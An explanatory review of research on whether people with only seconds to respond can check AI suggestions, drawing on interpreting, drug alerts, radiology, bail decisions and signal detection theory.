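# Do people check AI suggestions when they have only seconds to act?

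## What it means to check an AI suggestion in seconds

Human oversight of an AI system usually means that a person sees what the system suggests before it takes effect and can accept, change or reject it. Hospitals, emergency call centres and banks use versions of this arrangement, as do the makers of AI agents, which are programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves and often ask a person for permission first. In many of these settings, the person has only a few seconds to decide. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), has warned that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself produce better outcomes, and there is more reason to doubt the benefit when that person has only seconds to check.

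A student interpreter in Rome was translating an English speech about the labour market into Italian as the speaker talked. *Simultaneous Interpretation of Numbers and the Impact of Technological Support* (Desmet, Vandierendonck and Defrancq, 2018) explains that interpreters cannot predict numbers from context, and that even in real assignments they get close to one in five wrong or leave it out. To help with this, the student had InterpretBank, a program that listens to the speech and shows each number on a screen. When the speaker said 11.274 million, the screen showed "11.2 174 million", and the student said 174 million.

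The case comes from *Enhancing numerical accuracy in simultaneous interpreting students* (Russello and Carbutto, 2023), and the timing explains much of it. Half of the numbers took longer than 2.67 seconds to appear. Earlier research cited in the paper found that interpreters can stretch their lag behind the speaker by about two seconds without harm, and by three without serious disruption. By the time a number appeared, the students had little or no time left to think about it. It was also reasonable to trust the program, which displayed 51 of the speech's 64 numbers exactly right. Even so, other students who saw the same garbled display still got "11 million" from it.

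One slip cannot show whether the first student simply read out the screen. Russello and Carbutto classified the slip as a mishearing, and one number earlier the same student said "13%" when the screen correctly showed "13.374 million". We need to look at many suggestions to learn whether people with only seconds to act catch a machine's mistakes or pass them on.

### Checking, relaying and reflexive dismissal

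A person is *checking* a machine's suggestions when they respond differently to right and wrong ones because of something they noticed. *Relaying* means accepting suggestions whether they are right or wrong, and *reflexive dismissal* means rejecting them either way.

The review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* describes physicians who see so many pop-up alerts that they override the relevant ones along with the irrelevant. Interpreters can also come to dismiss suggestions. In *How usable are CAI tools in professional interpreting settings?* (Frittella, Prandi and Rodríguez, 2025), six experienced professional interpreters tried a display of numbers and terms during a patent hearing. One of them, who had tried such a tool once before, reported that the display showed "claim 1" and directly afterwards "claim 1,000,000". This interpreter had learned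 from experience to look away from it. Some colleagues consulted only the column they had found useful.

The three words describe what a person's decisions depend on, not how good those decisions are. Relaying may be sensible if a machine is right 999 times in 1,000 and its mistakes do little harm, and dismissing a warning may be sensible if it has never mattered.

The definition of checking includes the phrase "because of something they noticed" to exclude people who never look at the suggestions. Suppose an interpreter ignores the screen and relies on their ears. Their numbers will match the screen mostly when the screen is right and differ from it when the screen is wrong. This looks like excellent checking, although the interpreter has not looked at a single suggestion. This is a real possibility, since Defrancq and Fantinuoli, in *Automatic speech recognition in the booth* (2021), found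 that first-time users consulted a display with 96% precision for just over half of the numbers.

### Two reviewers with the same acceptance rate

The acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that people let through, is the easiest figure for organisations to get, because any system that logs clicks can produce it. But it is nearly useless for telling whether people check suggestions or just pass them on, as a small made-up example shows.

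An AI makes 100 suggestions, 90 right and 10 wrong. Reviewer A rejects 5 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. Reviewer B rejects 11 at random without reading any of them, which on average means about 10 right ones and 1 wrong one.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, of 100 | 89 | 89 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected, of 10 | 6 | about 1 |
| Right suggestions rejected, of 90 | 5 | about 10 |
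| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.056 | 0.11 |
| d′ | 1.85 | 0 |

Both reviewers accept 89 suggestions, so a manager who saw only that number could not tell the one who catches most of the errors from the one who might as well be guessing. Luck is not a plausible explanation for A's result, because someone who rejected 11 suggestions at random would catch six or more of the ten errors less than once in 10,000 attempts.

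Override rates, the share of warnings that people proceed past, have the same problem. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts, clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts, but the researchers judged 68.2% of the overrides they reviewed to be appropriate.

The lower rows of the table come from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out signals from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to people who oversee AI, with machine errors as the signals they have to spot. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong suggestions that the person rejects, which is 6 out of 10 for reviewer A. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of right suggestions that the person rejects, which is 5 out of 90 for reviewer A.

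The theory combines the two by assuming that every suggestion gives the reviewer some feeling that something is off. Wrong suggestions produce a stronger feeling on average, but the feeling varies, so some right suggestions seem wrong and some wrong ones seem fine. The reviewer rejects a suggestion when the feeling is strong enough. The outcome therefore depends on how well the feeling separates right suggestions from wrong ones, and on how strong it must be before the reviewer rejects a suggestion.

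The distance is *discrimination*, and its usual measure is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. For reviewer A, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.056), calculated from the exact fraction 5/90, is −1.593. d′ is the first value minus the second, or about 1.85. For reviewer B the two rates are equal, so their z values cancel and d′ is 0. A d′ of 0 means an inability to distinguish signal from noise (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*).

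The position of the line is *response bias*, a general leaning towards yes or no regardless of the evidence. Its usual measure is c, which is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. Here a positive c means reluctance to reject, and A's is 0.67. Suppose A becomes more suspicious without getting better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. To catch 9 errors out of 10 at the same d′, A would have to reject about 26 right suggestions instead of 5. A's score would still improve on a test that counted only caught errors. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, make this point about their own scoring in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. Because counting only caught errors would reward suspicion, they place true but surprising statements beside the errors and score false alarms as well.

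Some studies report only the difference between the two rejection rates. For A that is 60% minus 5.6%, or about 54 points. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that this difference still mixes discrimination with bias. For example, the suspicious version of A has the same d′ but a difference of 61 points, and a lenient version with the same d′, who catches 3 errors and rejects about 1 right suggestion, has a difference of 29. The difference is still a rough sign of whether a person is discriminating at all, because it is zero for anyone who decides at random.

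The d′ figure is free of bias only if both bell curves have the same width, which nobody can verify from plain accept-or-reject decisions. Calculating it also requires knowing which suggestions were wrong. Errors tend to be few, and most workplaces have identified fewer than ten. Even with ten, catching six is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

It matters whether an error comes from poor discrimination or from bias, because the two need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The cause is usually a change in bias, which remedies for poor discrimination would not fix. A short deadline could impair discrimination or change bias. *Keeping an Eye on AI (2026)*, a framework for human oversight, lists insufficient presentation time among the things that keep an overseer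 from detecting a cue at all, which would lower d′. Alternatively, the person might detect the cue just as well but need stronger evidence before rejecting the AI's suggestion.

Accuracy also doesn't show which of the two has changed. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people online to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did d′, which here measured how well people detected the theme, not AI errors. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present, so they made a different mix of mistakes, though about as many in total.

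### Catching errors and ending up with fewer of them

Reviewer A discriminates well between right and wrong answers, but the review may improve the results only slightly. The machine alone gave 90 correct answers. If A corrects all 6 rejected errors but also replaces the 5 rejected right answers with wrong ones, the total is 90 + 6 − 5 = 91. If A can correct only 3 of the 6 errors, the total is 88, which is worse than with no review. If Reviewer B likewise turns every rejected error into a right answer and every rejected right answer into a wrong one, the total is about 81.

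The trouble is that right suggestions outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so even a low false-alarm rate produces about as many needless rejections as catches. Peh and colleagues give the standard rule for where the line should go. A reviewer should reject only when the evidence is more likely to come from a wrong suggestion than from a right one by at least this factor:

(share right ÷ share wrong) × (stakes when the suggestion is right ÷ stakes when it is wrong)

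The stakes in each case are the benefit of deciding correctly plus the harm of deciding incorrectly. If the stakes are equal, the factor here is 9. Reviewer A rejects too readily, at about 3.4. With the line at 9, A would catch about 4 errors and spoil between 1 and 2 right answers, for a total of roughly 92. This is the highest total possible at this level of discrimination when all mistakes are equally bad.

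Accepting a wrong suggestion and rejecting a right one are often not equally harmful. If the stakes are nine times higher when the suggestion is wrong, the factor falls to 1, and A should reject far more suggestions. After A's review, 9 answers are wrong instead of 10, but only 4 of them are machine errors that A missed. A introduced the other 5. If the machine's errors are lethal doses and A's are short delays, the review does much more good than a one-point gain suggests.

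Actual people look much worse than reviewer A. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled 10 datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.43. (Berger and colleagues call following correct advice a "hit", the reverse of the labelling used here, but d′ is the same either way.) They did not study deadlines, so this is a benchmark for advice in general.

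On the whole, the people in these datasets stuck to their own first answers rather than relaying the AI's, sometimes when they should not have. On the hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, about chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time, so they would have done well to accept every suggestion. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on what the person can add, and someone who can add little can make the results much worse by overriding correct suggestions.

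### Who sets the pace, and who proposes

People may respond to an AI suggestion within a few seconds because of an *imposed deadline*, which is a time limit set by the task, or at *self-chosen speed*, when they could have taken longer. An interpreter faces an imposed deadline because the speaker keeps talking, and stopping to think means missing the next sentence. A warning on a doctor's screen can stay open for a minute, yet many people close such warnings almost at once. Someone who fails to check under an imposed deadline may simply lack the time. At self-chosen speed, there must be another reason, perhaps how useful the person expects the message to be, and extra seconds may go unused.

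The other distinction is whether the machine or the person proposes first. The machine may propose something for the person to check, as with the number on the interpreter's screen, or it may warn about a choice the person is making, as drug alerts do. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* describes messages that interrupt professionals as they select a medicine that could interact with another the patient takes.

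The easiest response depends on whether the machine proposes an action or warns about one. Going along with a proposal takes no effort, so a hurried person will tend to pass it on unchecked. A warning comes after the person has already decided and wants to get on, so the easiest response is to dismiss it. A single acceptance rate for both cases would mean very little, because accepting a warning means undoing one's own decision.

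Combining the two distinctions gives a grid with a place for each setting in which researchers have looked at fast human review.

| | Imposed deadline | Self-chosen speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine proposes, person checks** | Interpreting with a number display; live captioning; emergency calls; live procedures such as colonoscopy; laboratory tasks with a countdown | Approving the actions of AI agents; laboratory tasks without a countdown |
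| **Person proposes, machine warns** | Orders on a trading desk while prices move | Drug alerts; pop-up warnings on a trading desk |

The cells overlap somewhat. A doctor performing a colonoscopy can hold the instrument still for a second look, and an emergency dispatcher can ask one more question, though the delay is bad for the patient. Trading desks appear twice because a moving market puts time pressure on every order, but a trader can still stop to read a pop-up. The Citigroup trader who clicked past one in 2022 could have done so. The lower left cell contains few cases, and evidence from the other three does not necessarily apply to it.

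### Automation bias

Much of the research on these settings uses the term *automation bias*. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the classic definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to *commission errors*, where people act on machine output that is wrong, and *omission errors*, where they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

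The interpreting student supplies a possible example of each. If "174 million" did come from the screen, it was a commission error. Earlier in the speech the program failed to display the year 2013, and the student left it out, which may have been an omission error. (The program also failed to display the next number, 6.2 million, and the student got that one right unaided.)

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment designed to produce both kinds of error. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect software raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than people who had no alerts. They also acted on false alerts. The omission errors expose a gap in the d′ measure set out above, which scores responses to messages and so leaves out problems missed when no alert appears.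 A person could have a high d′ on the alerts that appear and still have stopped looking for problems that don't trigger one.

Commission errors are also hard to count fairly because, to attribute them to the AI's influence, a researcher needs to know what the person would have done without it. Reviewer A let 4 wrong suggestions through, but those may have been difficult cases that A would have got wrong alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in the same images twice, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. They counted only the cases in which an expert had been right alone and then followed wrong advice, and found a rate of about 7%. This method requires people to judge the same case twice, which isn't possible during a live speech or an emergency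 call.

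## The view that people mostly relay the machine

On the most pessimistic view, people with only seconds to decide relay nearly all of the AI's suggestions, and trying harder would not help much. Policymakers tend to assume otherwise. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard in US plans for government AI. Critics reply that the phrase is too vague to ensure any oversight (*Humanwashing*, 2026).

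The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned whether people can check a computer's decisions in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. A company automates a process because a computer does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure the computer does it properly. If engineers can fully specify a decision, the computer makes it faster than a person could, weighs more factors and applies the criteria more exactly. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called the operator's job "an impossible task", since it is unclear whose decision should stand in a disagreement if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

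Having to act quickly makes checking harder still. Operators who ran a plant by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly has none of that background and acts on very little information. Forcing people to engage with the machine's output doesn't reliably help either, even when the task demands more than clicking "approve". Plants made operators keep a written log so that they would pay attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

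Part of this argument applies poorly to AI, though the point about speed still holds. Nobody fully specified the rules by which a speech recogniser turns sound into text, and the person may have information the software lacks. The interpreter in Rome, for example, could hear the speaker.

In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued that once a computer has offered a solution, people tend to disregard contrary information or not look for it, and that time pressure can make this worse. Cummings still wanted people to take an active part in decisions in air traffic control and military command, rather than leave them to the computer, because conditions there keep changing and no decision aid is perfectly reliable.

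### What fits into three seconds

To check a suggestion by reading and reasoning, a person has to:

1. notice that it has appeared
2. read it
3. recall or fetch some independent evidence
4. compare the two
5. respond.

Adults read silently at 240 to 260 words a minute on average, according to a meta-analysis cited in *A Lingering Question Addressed*. The participants in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* read at 252. At 240 words a minute, a person can read 12 words in three seconds if they do nothing else. If noticing the message and pressing a key take half a second each (a guess), they have time to read eight. A 60-word permission request would take 15 seconds to read.

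People with only seconds to act can still have time to notice and read a suggestion if it is short, but they run out of time first when they have to find independent evidence. Suppose a hospital system proposes a drug dose in 12 words, and the evidence against it is a 12-word line in the patient's record. Even if the record is already open at the right line, reading both takes six seconds, not counting the time needed to compare them.

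A person with three seconds can only check whether the suggestion fits what they already know. An interpreter at a patent hearing can distrust "claim 1,000,000" without looking anything up. But if 15 mg and 50 mg are both common doses, a doctor who doesn't remember the patient's details cannot tell from the number which is right. If this view is right, people will catch some glaring errors and miss plausible ones. If improvements in AI systems remove glaring errors first, quick human review will catch a shrinking share of the errors that remain.

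This view also predicts that small extensions of the deadline will make little difference to checking. Going from three seconds to five lets a person read eight more words, but that is still too little time to find and read a second source. These reading speeds are averages for ordinary text, and people probably read code or drug names more slowly. A single number takes less time to read, but the person still needs something to compare it with.

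### Blame without control

When an organisation keeps a person in place who can't really check the machine, one consequence, intended or not, is that somebody is available to take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, then at the research institute Data & Society, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation.

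In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel, supposedly ready to take over. The local police chief soon told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault and that the driver could face charges. Federal investigators later found that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that Uber's system disabled the car's own safety features whenever the system was driving. The driver's conduct also mattered, since police said she had been streaming a television show. But Elish questions whether anyone should have been given that job, because people are so bad at taking over from automation at the last moment.

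Tesla's 2015 proposal for automatic lane changes is closer to a quick approval. Drivers would approve each change by using the turn signal, which takes only a moment and leaves them responsible.

Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, and does not claim that every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. Not all of her cases involve people relaying the machine. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, operators overrode an automatic safety system that had correctly started emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators couldn't tell that the system was right. They believed there was too much water and shut the pumps off.

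Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, applies similar doubts to the law. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot do what the policies ask, because they approve bad outputs and override good ones. The policies then make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors escape responsibility. Green would require agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it.

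Green also argues that judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one. A reviewer who reaches a different answer must still decide which one to trust. Time pressure makes this harder, and the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him on overseers who "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. But Green treats how well human oversight could work at best as an open empirical question, so his case against current policies does not prove that fast checking is impossible.

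### Why following the machine is safer for the reviewer

People may also relay suggestions because it is in their interest. Accepting takes one click, while rejecting usually means doing the work again or explaining the decision. People can also blame the machine if they accept a wrong suggestion, but not if they reject a right one. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this difference formally by treating an error as worse for the decision-maker if they deviated from the recommendation.

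Reviewer A from the earlier example shows how strong the effect could be. With equal stakes, A's best cut-off was a factor of 9, which catches about 4 of the 10 errors. If fear of blame triples A's personal stakes when the suggestion is right, the factor rises to 27, and A catches only about 2 errors and accepts about 98 of the 100 suggestions. A now looks like someone who relays everything, although A's d′ is still 1.85.

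People who hold this view often use both the time-budget argument and the incentive argument, but the two describe different problems. Too little time makes people worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Fear of blame makes them reluctant to act on what they have noticed, and an employer could reduce that fear by changing who gets blamed. Incentives would also make people worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones only if they stopped looking because they expected to accept anyway.

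There is decent evidence that people are blamed more for a mistake when the machine got it right than when it made the same mistake. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 lay people acted as jurors in made-up malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Half of the jurors sided against the radiologist when the AI had missed it too, but nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. When the case involved no AI, just over 56% did.

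Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later study by some of the same researchers, which varied how the radiologist had worked. Each of 282 mock jurors read one of two versions of a case in which the AI had correctly flagged a scan and the radiologist had disagreed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's flag already in place, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. A person with three seconds to act has no time for the extra reading that protects the radiologist.

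Bail decisions offer some evidence of how professionals, rather than mock jurors, behave. Kentucky judges already had access to an algorithm's risk rating for each defendant when, in June 2011, the state began recommending no money bail in low- and moderate-risk cases. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the cut-off, though it should have had no effect if judges cared only about the information. Albright considers this consistent with judges facing less blame for a bad outcome when they had followed the recommendation.

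*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Together with Albright's study, this suggests that outside pressure can change how often a professional follows a machine. But the judges in both studies had more than a few seconds to decide, since Albright notes that bail decisions take minutes, and neither study shows whether they would have spotted a bad recommendation.

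### What the view predicts

If people mostly relay the machine's suggestions, they should reject wrong ones hardly more often than right ones, so d′ should be close to zero. A person working with an AI should also do no better than the AI alone. These predictions apply to machines that make suggestions. When a machine gives warnings, people short of time should reflexively dismiss them instead.

The evidence supports the second prediction fairly well. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to pool experiments from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

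These results count against human review, but they don't fit relaying very well, because someone who accepts everything gets exactly the AI's results. An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, separated the cases by whether the human or the AI was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports its figures. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone, so people must have been changing right answers, as they did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. Where the human was better, the combination outperformed the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations, which is also hard to explain if people were passing everything on.

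Neither meta-analysis was limited to decisions made in seconds. A defender of the view can therefore argue that people interfere with the machine's suggestions only when they have time, and otherwise relay them. Laboratory experiments with deadlines can test this claim.

Reviewers may also have little to add. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared over 420 online participants with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions ranging from science to spotting deception. The AI was wrong and the humans right on only 8.9% of the questions. Choosing between their answers according to how confident each was gave 69.3% accuracy, against 68.9% for the AI alone. The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers on questions where it was unsure. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because people adopted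 correct suggestions. On questions where the AI was wrong, the gain was not statistically significant. The participants were not specialists, and experts would presumably have added more.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups combining humans and AI were more accurate than either alone because the two made different errors. Combining separate diagnoses differs from checking a suggestion on the spot, because a person who has already formed a diagnosis has independent evidence that someone with three seconds to check lacks.

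To refute the view, a study would have to find people who, with a few seconds to respond, reliably reject plausible wrong suggestions far more often than right ones. They would also have to look at the suggestions, unlike the interpreter who ignores the screen, and do better with the AI than they or the AI do alone. Catching glaring errors would not be enough, because that is consistent with the time-budget argument. It would also help to compare the result with the d′ of about 0.43 that Berger and colleagues' figures imply for advice in general. If people scored about the same with three seconds, the deadline could hardly be what stops them from checking.

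### Where the argument is weakest

The time budget is based on a person who checks a suggestion by reading a message and then reasoning about it. Sometimes people already have the information they need to check. An interpreter has just heard the number that appears on the screen, and a doctor performing a colonoscopy is looking at the same image as the software. A trained person may also recognise at a glance that something is wrong, without going through the five steps.

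Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning. If engineers could not provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. She thought operators might "buy time" in slightly slower failures by using responses they had practised until they were automatic. That would take frequent training on a realistic simulator and enough understanding of system failures to cover every kind.

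## The view that trained people can catch errors quickly

People who are more hopeful about quick checking start from the practised, automatic response that Bainbridge described. They argue that experienced people often recognise a problem without reasoning their way to it, so the time it takes to read and compare hardly limits them. They add that people have knowledge that the machine lacks. They blame failures to catch errors on poor screens and constant false alarms.

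### Recognising instead of reasoning

The best-known account of fast expert decisions comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how fire commanders decide what to do when they have no time to weigh up options. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience, each about one difficult incident. The interviews covered 156 points at which the commander could have done something else. In over 80% of them, the commander had recognised the situation as a familiar type and done what that type usually calls for. Commanders showed signs of comparing options side by side in fewer than 12%.

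*Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995) reports that about 80% of the firefighters' decisions took less than a minute. The firefighters told Klein they had never made any decisions. One had taken his hoses inside a burning house because attacking the fire from outside would have driven it deeper into the building, and no alternative had occurred to him.

Klein's *recognition-primed decision model* describes how this works. In the simplest case, a person recognizes the situation as a familiar type, so they know what to expect, which cues matter, which goals are realistic and what to do. If something then violates their expectations, they look for another explanation of the situation. If they aren't sure the usual response will work, they imagine carrying it out, and change or drop it if they foresee it failing.

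The expectations are the part that helps people check an AI. Someone who already expects a certain kind of answer may notice at once that a suggestion doesn't fit, as the interpreter at the patent hearing did.

However, the firefighters were acting on their own ideas, not reviewing someone else's. The study relied on their memories of unusual fires and didn't measure how often recognition led to the right decision. Klein later looked at 25 poor decisions and found that inexperience was by far the most common reason. In some cases, though, the person had all the information they needed but explained each clue away. A plausible suggestion from a machine that is usually right could make clues easier to explain away.

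### Judging a mammogram in half a second

Studies of radiologists provide better evidence, because researchers can show them an image very briefly and then check their answers. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* describes an early experiment in which experienced radiologists noticed more than 70% of abnormalities in chest X-rays shown for a fifth of a second.

Evans, Haygood and Cooper (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, report that radiologists who saw mammograms for half a second could tell normal from abnormal ones with a d′ of about 1. In the group's earlier experiments, 55 radiologists with at least five years' experience each saw 100 mammograms, half of them with subtle abnormalities, for 0.25 to 2 seconds, and rated how abnormal each one looked from 0 to 100. Their d′ was also about 1, while people with no medical training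 scored about 0.25, which did not differ significantly from chance. Specialists in cervical smear tests scored about 1.2 on images from their own field.

When the researchers asked some of the radiologists to click on the problem, they did no better than chance, so they seem to have reacted to the overall look of the image. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* found this impression about as informative after half a second as with no time limit, while untrained people stayed at chance either way. Training therefore seems to matter more than time for the first impression, though not for the final diagnosis. In normal reading, expert radiologists reach a d′ of 2.5 to 3.

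These results count against a strict version of the time-budget argument, since the abnormalities were subtle and the radiologists had no time to reason. But a d′ of 1 is not much to rely on. In the earlier example of 100 suggestions, a reviewer with a d′ of 1 and no bias toward accepting or rejecting would catch about 7 of the 10 errors and reject about 28 of the 90 right suggestions. If missing an error and rejecting a right suggestion were equally bad, that reviewer would do best to accept nearly every suggestion, catching fewer than 1 in 20 errors.

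First impressions of the same image also vary between viewings. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, showed 39 readers the same 160 mammograms twice, at least a month apart, for half a second each time. Only 13 were consistent enough to meet the usual minimum standard, and readers agreed poorly with one another. The researchers concluded that radiologists should keep searching even if nothing feels wrong. However, they had chosen hard images, half of them from women whose cancer was diagnosed only at a later screening.

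None of these experiments showed the radiologists an AI's suggestion. A glance is useful as a check only if it picks up something the software misses. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* reports that a glance adds to what both people and machines get from detailed inspection. But *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* reports that software can predict that impression from the image. If so, developers could build the same signal into the AI, and the person's glance would add less.

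### When to trust a quick judgement

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, worked with Klein for several years to find out where they disagreed. They ended up agreeing on most things. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition:

- The setting must have regular cues, meaning signs with a stable link to what happens next or to which actions work.
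- The person must have had a real chance to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is both quick and clear.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although they couldn't explain how at first. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because wrong intuitions feel the same as right ones.

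Applying the conditions to an interpreter, a prescriber and a trader gives three different results.

An interpreter works with regular cues, since speech follows stable patterns. An interpreter who hears a number clearly gets immediate feedback on the number display by comparing the two, but that is when they need the display least. If they missed the number, they have nothing to compare the display with, and the speech moves on without a correction.

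A prescriber also works in a fairly regular setting, but feedback on drug alerts is slow. If a doctor dismisses an alert and the patient comes to harm a week later, the doctor may never hear about it. But the doctor learns straight away that dismissing the alert let them finish the order. After hundreds of dismissals with no visible harm, they may conclude that the alerts don't matter, even if a few did.

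A trader gets feedback fastest, because prices move within seconds. But Kahneman and Klein regard the future price of a single stock as close to unpredictable, so a profit or loss is weak evidence of whether the decision was good. A trader could still learn to spot an order that is ten times too large, because normal order sizes are regular and a big mistake soon becomes obvious. Kahneman and Klein call this mix of skill at some tasks and not others "fractionated expertise", and they think it is the rule in most professions. A person may therefore reliably catch one kind of machine error and be useless at catching another.

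The mammogram results suggest that people can develop some skill at quick judgments without prompt feedback on every case. Radiologists may not learn that they missed a cancer until the next screening round, about two years later, yet they still become somewhat skilled at judging mammograms at a glance. Perhaps they learn enough from the cases they do flag, which biopsies confirm or rule out much sooner.

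### What people know that the machine doesn't

Even a person who is less accurate than the AI overall could improve on it by using information it lacks. A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray probably means pneumonia if the patient has had a persistent cough. Without the cough, cancer becomes more likely. An AI given only the X-ray cannot take the cough into account.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this argument with 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 working paper revised in November 2025. The radiologists read X-rays with the patient's clinical history, with predictions from an AI called CheXpert, with both or with neither. They estimated the probability of each disease, and the researchers compared their estimates with the verdict of five experienced chest specialists.

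The clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdict. The AI's predictions made no significant difference to their accuracy on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The predictions did influence the radiologists, moving their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. They helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure.

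To explain this, the researchers modelled how the radiologists combined the two sources:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × strength of the AI's evidence + d × log odds before seeing it

Someone who combines the two perfectly has b and d equal to 1, and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new to them. The radiologists' estimated d was 0.87, close to ideal, but their b was only 0.26. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI has new evidence that should quadruple the odds. The radiologist should move to 50%, but with these weights would move only to about 30%.

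This first mistake, underweighting the AI, would waste some of its value but do no harm, because the radiologist would still adjust their estimate in the right direction. The harm comes from treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, when both come largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a very suspicious shadow and the AI gives a 30% chance of disease. If that is higher than its figure for most patients, the radiologist may take it as further evidence of disease. But 30% is low for an image this suspicious and should be reassuring. The researchers estimate that this mistake would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 21.5% of readings.

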